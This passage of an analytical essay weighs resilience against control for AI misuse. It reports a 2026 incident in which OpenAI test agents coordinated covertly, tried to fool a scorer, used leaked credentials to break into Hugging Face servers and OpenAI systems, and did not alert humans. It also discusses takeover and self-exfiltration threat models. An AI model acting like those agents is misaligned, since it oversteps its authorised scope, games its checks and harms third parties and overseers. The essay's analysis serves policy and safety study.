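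Whether this kind of training makes people too suspicious depends on how it is done. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on 1,200 Americans. The lessons improved people's ability to tell real from fake by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real images. Other studies found a cost. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training made people nearly 20 points better at recognising fake faces and 5 points worse at recognising real ones. If a share *f* of the images is fake, the change in overall accuracy is about

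$$20f - 5(1-f)$$

percentage points. In a test where half of the images are fake, that is a gain of 7.5 points. In a feed where one image in 20 is fake, it is a loss of 3.75. The training pays off only where more than one image in five is fake.

#### Training professionals

Kamali and colleagues trained 32 American intelligence analysts, who are more likely to work in such conditions. An expert spent half an hour showing them the typical flaws of AI-generated images and warned them not to rely too much on any single clue. Their accuracy rose from 72% to about 81%, mostly because they wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. With so few analysts, the true gain could be from 3 to 15 percentage points. They also took the second test immediately after the lesson. Kamali and colleagues cite other studies showing that professional experience alone gives no reliable advantage, so even specialists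 may need specific practice.

Professionals also have the advantage of being able to check. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services but meant that its staff did not have to judge the picture. Similarly, a help desk can call employees back on a known number, and a DNA supplier can verify a customer before shipping an order. Staff can learn such a rule in minutes, and it works just as well against a perfect fake. For security and laboratory staff, training in what to check is likely to stay useful longer than training in what a fake looks like.

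### When the AI argues back

A model that talks with someone can answer each objection as it comes up. In three experiments, AISI and academic partners had almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss political questions with one of 19 models (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, December 2025). Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Adapting the arguments to the individual added less. More than a third of the change in opinion remained a month later.

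The most persuasive models worked mainly by filling the conversation with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Roozenbeek and colleagues' inoculation videos teach people to notice emotional language, scapegoating and personal attacks, but a calm list of claims, some of them false, contains none of these. To resist it, a person would have to check the claims, but Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to check false stories sometimes made people believe them more.

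Knowing that the speaker is an AI doesn't seem to help much either. In a 2025 experiment, Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a policy. They told some readers that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. Nearly everyone believed the label, but the labels did not significantly change how much the argument persuaded them. This is reasonable, because an argument can be sound whoever makes it. A label would be more useful against impersonation, where the deception depends on who is speaking, but a criminal with an open-weight model can leave the label out.

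### Who has to teach, and who has checked

Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who work with these systems understand them well enough. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Both versions are aimed more at careless use and overreliance than at crime. For example, an employee who knows that chatbots can invent legal citations may check the ones they are given.

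It would be hard to tell whether such a duty prevents any harm. A review cited by Kamali and colleagues found that most surveys of AI literacy ask people to rate themselves, and that there is little evidence the surveys measure what they are supposed to. An employer could raise its staff's scores just by making employees more confident, and they might then check a chatbot's answers less often.

International programmes for the public are small. UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, ran 26 media-literacy programmes in 59 countries and regions in 2022 and 2023 for just under $5 million (Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2024, *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation*). That is about $85,000 per country or region over two years.

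Few education programmes have been rigorously evaluated. The Bihar curriculum had a randomised trial. The YouTube campaign had a comparison group, but its evaluation measured only one answer, given within a day. Facebook's "Tips to Spot False News" improved Americans' ability to tell true from false headlines by 26.5%, according to Kamali and colleagues, but the improvement faded, and the tips did not help people who seldom used social media. In Sweden, 516 school students played *Bad News* and gained 0.06 standard deviations, but the study had no comparison group. Phishing courses have had the most careful trials and did poorly in them, yet American health authorities recommend monthly simulations for medium and large healthcare organisations.

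### Whose job should it be?

Critics object that education moves the burden from those who build a dangerous technology to those it harms. For example, a company earns money from a voice-cloning tool while pensioners have to learn to doubt their grandchildren's voices. If the training fails, it is also easy to blame the victim for not paying attention. The burden is uneven, too. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, before any training, people aged 18 to 24 recognised fake faces better than older groups did. The total time required is also easy to underestimate because it is spread across so many people. Half an hour of training for a million people takes 500,000 hours, or about 280 years of full-time work.

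The evidence on phishing supports this objection. Hydari and colleagues found that most repeat clicking comes from lasting differences between people. If that is right, and most staff click sooner or later, an organisation that relies on nobody clicking has put the responsibility in the wrong place. Filters and limits on what each account can open protect employees whether or not they are careful.

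Education still matters because sometimes nobody else can help. A criminal can clone a voice with a downloaded model and make an ordinary phone call, and the model's developer has no way to intervene. The person who answers is then the last defence, and it would be strange to leave them uninformed because someone else ought to have prevented the call. Education also does not remove anyone else's duties. A government can fund a school course and still hold a developer liable for releasing a tool without reasonable safeguards.

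This reply justifies education as an addition to other protections, but it doesn't justify a company or government offering a course instead of a protection it could have provided itself. A bank that delays suspicious transfers also protects customers who wouldn't have finished the training.

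## Can resilience replace control?

The case for resilience is strongest for harms that people can repair and learn from before the next attack. For example, a bank that fails to stop a fraudulent transfer can still refund the customer. Critics of control ask which attackers a safeguard stops and for how long, and they should ask the same questions about resilience, their own proposal.

### Harms that nobody can repair

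A hospital can restore locked files from a backup, but it cannot undo the theft of patient records or a death. When a harm cannot be undone, resilience consists only of avoidance and defence, and these can fail just as a filter can. In the extreme case, Bostrom's vulnerable world, there is no defence either. Bernardi and colleagues' cycle of adaptation also requires failures small enough for a society to survive and study.

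The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that the world will usually get such small failures first. Governments hate preparing for a threat but react strongly once it has struck, so campaigners should demand early action only where waiting for the first shock would be too late. The post puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in this category, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. It argues that governments would respond to hacking with open-weight models long before the damage became unbearable. It makes a similar argument about bioterrorism, since most bioterrorists are incompetent and AI will make their attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly. The first AI-assisted attack might therefore kill two people instead of one, and governments would then ban open weights.

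The post concedes that attacks may be too rare to give this warning. Going from twice to 1,000 times as deadly takes about nine doublings. If each doubling took two months, the world would have 18 months in which to see a small attack. With an average of *λ* attempts a year, the chance of seeing none in that time is

$$e^{-1.5\lambda},$$

which is 47% for one attempt every two years and 5% for two attempts a year. Astral Codex Ten expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well, and expects hacking alone to alarm governments enough.

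That may be right, but a ban would not remove the models already in circulation. The plan works only if the first shock comes from a model much weaker than the one that could do the worst damage. Models' hacking abilities, at least, have sometimes grown in large jumps.

### When the next threat arrives before the last defence

The adaptation buffer is the time before a dangerous ability spreads from the frontier. Suppose it lasts *g* months, and society needs *d* months from the start of the buffer to put a defence in place. If *d* is larger than *g*, people are exposed for *d* − *g* months. With a buffer of six months, a browser maker that needs only weeks can finish before the ability spreads. Water companies that need three years to replace old equipment are exposed for 30 months. If a new ability requiring that kind of work appeared every year, an average of 30/12 = 2.5 such abilities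 would be widespread without a defence at any time.

Cutting the work from three years to two would lower that average to 1.5. Keeping each ability private for another six months instead would lower it to 2. Resilience shortens *d* and control lengthens *g*, so progress on either reduces how much is needed from the other.

Control can also make *d* longer. The programmer antirez argues that when developers restrict models that find security flaws, open-source maintainers outside the special programmes miss bugs they could have found, while determined attackers get access to the best models or train open-weight ones for the purpose. This is a real drawback, but maintainers in Project Glasswing were short of time for repairs, and more access to models that find flaws would not have given them more time.

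### Countries that cannot adapt as quickly

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation requires working institutions, as well as organisations with enough money and technical skill to monitor AI and respond to it. A rich country may have engineers who can restart a power grid and laboratories that can identify an unfamiliar virus. In a country without them, the same attack causes more damage and longer disruption. A published model reaches both countries, so good defences in the rich one do not justify a careless release.

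Suppose a developer releases a model for download, which leads to 1,000 attempted attacks in each of two countries. The rich country stops 90% of them and the poor one 30%, so 100 succeed in the first and 700 in the second. If the rich country stopped 95% instead, the total would fall only from 800 to 750. If the developer instead kept the model on its own computers and blocked half of the attempts, successful attacks would halve in both countries, for a total of 400, without the victims having to do anything.

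Some of the damage would be slow and hard to measure. A region trying to introduce digital banking might give up after repeated thefts and stay with cash, or buy a protected system from abroad and come to depend on its supplier. A new government might face false stories in dozens of local languages and have no contacts at the large platforms that could remove them.

Poor countries vary in how well they can protect themselves. India can adapt in ways that the Democratic Republic of Congo can't, and a place with few connected systems gives hackers less to attack. Some protections also work everywhere, as the repaired version of Firefox is the same in every country. And withholding models harms poor countries too, because open weights let them use AI without a foreign host. The argument therefore justifies caution mainly about abilities whose defences depend on hospitals, power grids and other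 things that a country cannot download. For pandemics, rich countries have a selfish reason to support such caution, since an outbreak that spreads unnoticed in one country can reach all the others.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any person telling them to. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet, but they shared Artifactory, a service from which they could install software.

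METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI. They report that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are thought to be impossible to break into through the specified flaw. On 8 July, an agent stuck on one of these programs created a folder in Artifactory whose name was a request for help. Other agents found it and replied in the same way. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

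Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scorer to check whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags.

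On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal private files. About 11 hours later, another agent was running its own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

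In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that this was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another agent refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

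OpenAI had missed several warnings. Axios reports that an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board in May, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. OpenAI's security staff began to uncover the activity only on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator access to part of the company's own cloud systems.

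METR's investigation had serious limits. The researchers could not read about 1,300 enormous transcripts themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and they warn that it may have described the agents too charitably. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. Commenters on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, objected to calling such an investigation independent. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Hugging Face and OpenAI have also described the main events, so what the agents did is much less uncertain than why they did it.

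### Harm without a misuser

Checking users' identities would not have prevented this attack, and no user was hiding a criminal purpose. Treating misuse as the whole problem leaves out such cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies.

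Hugging Face's defences, by contrast, did not depend on anyone's intentions. On 16 July, five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible, the company announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Resilience is supposed to work this way, whichever model attacks. But Hugging Face contained the attack only after the agents had reached dozens of servers, and it was an unusually skilled victim. When hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, it used its own copy of a model.

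Hugging Face could also protect only itself. The agents it had locked out were still running, and agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems for six more days. Only OpenAI could stop the tests and lock away the research model, which it did. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* warns that a model could eventually copy its own weights to computers elsewhere. In that case, even the developer might be unable to stop it. OpenAI had switched off its hacking filters for the test, so the break-in doesn't show that the safeguards on its products would have failed. METR thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

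Some people conclude that the greatest danger comes from the most advanced systems inside laboratories. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody yet knows how to give AI reliably safe goals, so open weights are not undermining a solution that the big companies already have. If those companies did find one, their lead of about six months would give them time to warn everyone and prepare before open-weight models became as dangerous. A commenter on *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* interprets Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, as saying that agents will probably be able to run themselves without permission within six months, starting with a hidden operation inside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. On this reading, Cotra isn't predicting a takeover in that time.

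*AI researchers and executives continue to underestimate*, an essay on the risks of open models, replies that even very careful companies cannot prevent a loss of control worldwide, because most of their defences do not work for models that anyone can run. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. These views are more compatible than they seem. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a laboratory and some months later in a model that anyone can download, so preventing an accident in the laboratory does not prevent a later one with the downloadable model.

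Society can do little to prepare for a model it doesn't know exists. In *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) says the break-in exposed "a huge blind spot in AI policy". Much now depends on goodwill. Platformer notes that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* proposes outside auditors for all internal use of AI models, compulsory logs for untested models and compulsory reports of serious incidents. All three proposals are forms of control, but they limit what developers may do in private rather than what the public may do with a model.

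### What the two approaches achieve together

Suppose that 200 attacks a year would succeed if a country had neither control nor special defences. Control that stops 80% of them leaves 40, and defences that stop 70% leave 60. With both in place, the number is

$$200 \times (1-0.8) \times (1-0.7) = 12.$$

This assumes control and the defences fail independently, which is probably too optimistic. Control mostly stops people with little skill, and the attackers who remain may also be good at evading defences. If the defences stopped only 40% of their attacks, 24 of the 40 would succeed. In the worst case, the defences can stop only attacks that control has already stopped, and all 40 succeed. If the two had opposite weaknesses, they could stop all 200 attacks. A single intrusion can also weaken several protections at once. The agents that entered OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets,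 including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Going from 200 attacks to 12 is a reduction of 94%, which would be an enormous success against fraud. It looks very different if a single success can be catastrophic. Suppose each successful attack has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The formula for repeated attempts then gives:

| Protection | Successful attacks a year | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance in ten years |
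|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 200 | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| Defences only | 60 | 45% | 99.8% |
| Control only | 40 | 33% | 98% |
| Both | 12 | 11% | 70% |

To keep the ten-year risk at 1%, the country could allow only one successful attack in the decade. Alternatively, it could make each successful attack less likely to become a catastrophe. If vaccines, cleaner air and early detection cut that chance from 1% to 0.01%, the ten-year risk with 12 successful attacks a year would fall from 70% to about 1.2%. For the worst harms, then, the most valuable kind of resilience limits how far the damage spreads after an attack succeeds.

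### Where to put the effort

Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to relying almost entirely on resilience. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique by oliviahelens, summarises a main reason for their view, which is that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures based on the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence will make things worse. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan therefore look for ways to improve resilience without extraordinary government intervention. Their position is strong on fraud and ordinary hacking, where victims can usually recover and society gets many chances to learn. It would be much weaker if attackers with downloaded models regularly got into organisations that had installed every update and separated their backups. If the laboratory trial were repeated with current models and most novices finished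 the core tasks, that should also count against it.

Most researchers in this debate treat resilience as a supplement to control, or control as a way to gain time for resilience. Their position depends on how long restrictions last and what defenders do in the meantime. If open-weight models trailed restricted ones by two weeks instead of several months, withholding a model would gain almost nothing, and the money used to enforce restrictions would do more good if spent on hospitals and software repair. Longer restrictions would be easier to justify if abilities kept arriving in jumps that no defence could match.

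Others believe that neither approach is enough and that developers should stop building more advanced systems. A dangerous system exists inside a company before anyone releases it, and its developers cannot reliably predict what it will do. If it were much more intelligent than they are, it might behave well until nobody could stop it, so people would have no smaller disaster to learn from first. The only sufficient protection would be not to build such a system until someone knows how to make it safe. A halt would also help against misuse. In the water companies example, no new abilities would appear, and engineers would eventually finish defending against the existing ones.

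Developers have shown that they can pause for a while. OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the break-in, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, mentions that Anthropic also temporarily paused some training. A lasting halt would require every capable developer to stop, including those in China, and governments would have to be able to verify it. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don't Include Open Source AI* argues that a slowdown at the leading laboratories might reduce the danger from their own systems but leave catastrophic risks from less capable models. If only those laboratories stopped, open-weight developers could catch up within about half a year, and defenders would lose the advantage of having better models. Even a worldwide halt would leave today's models in circulation. Halting is therefore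 not enough to prevent misuse, but this does not rebut the argument about systems inside laboratories.

Advocates of a halt should reconsider if researchers found a reliable way to check a model's goals, even in models trained to hide them. Good behaviour in ordinary tests would not be enough, because models can often recognise a test. Several years of audited internal use without a serious escape would be better evidence, though still not conclusive about much more capable systems. Opponents of a halt should reconsider if AI agents kept control of a company's computers after its staff tried to remove the agents.

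After an attack, each side could easily claim that events had proved it right. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine predictions about how the first major terrorist attack with AI may happen. Events could prove these predictions wrong, so Casper and colleagues have made it harder for themselves to claim they were right whatever happens.
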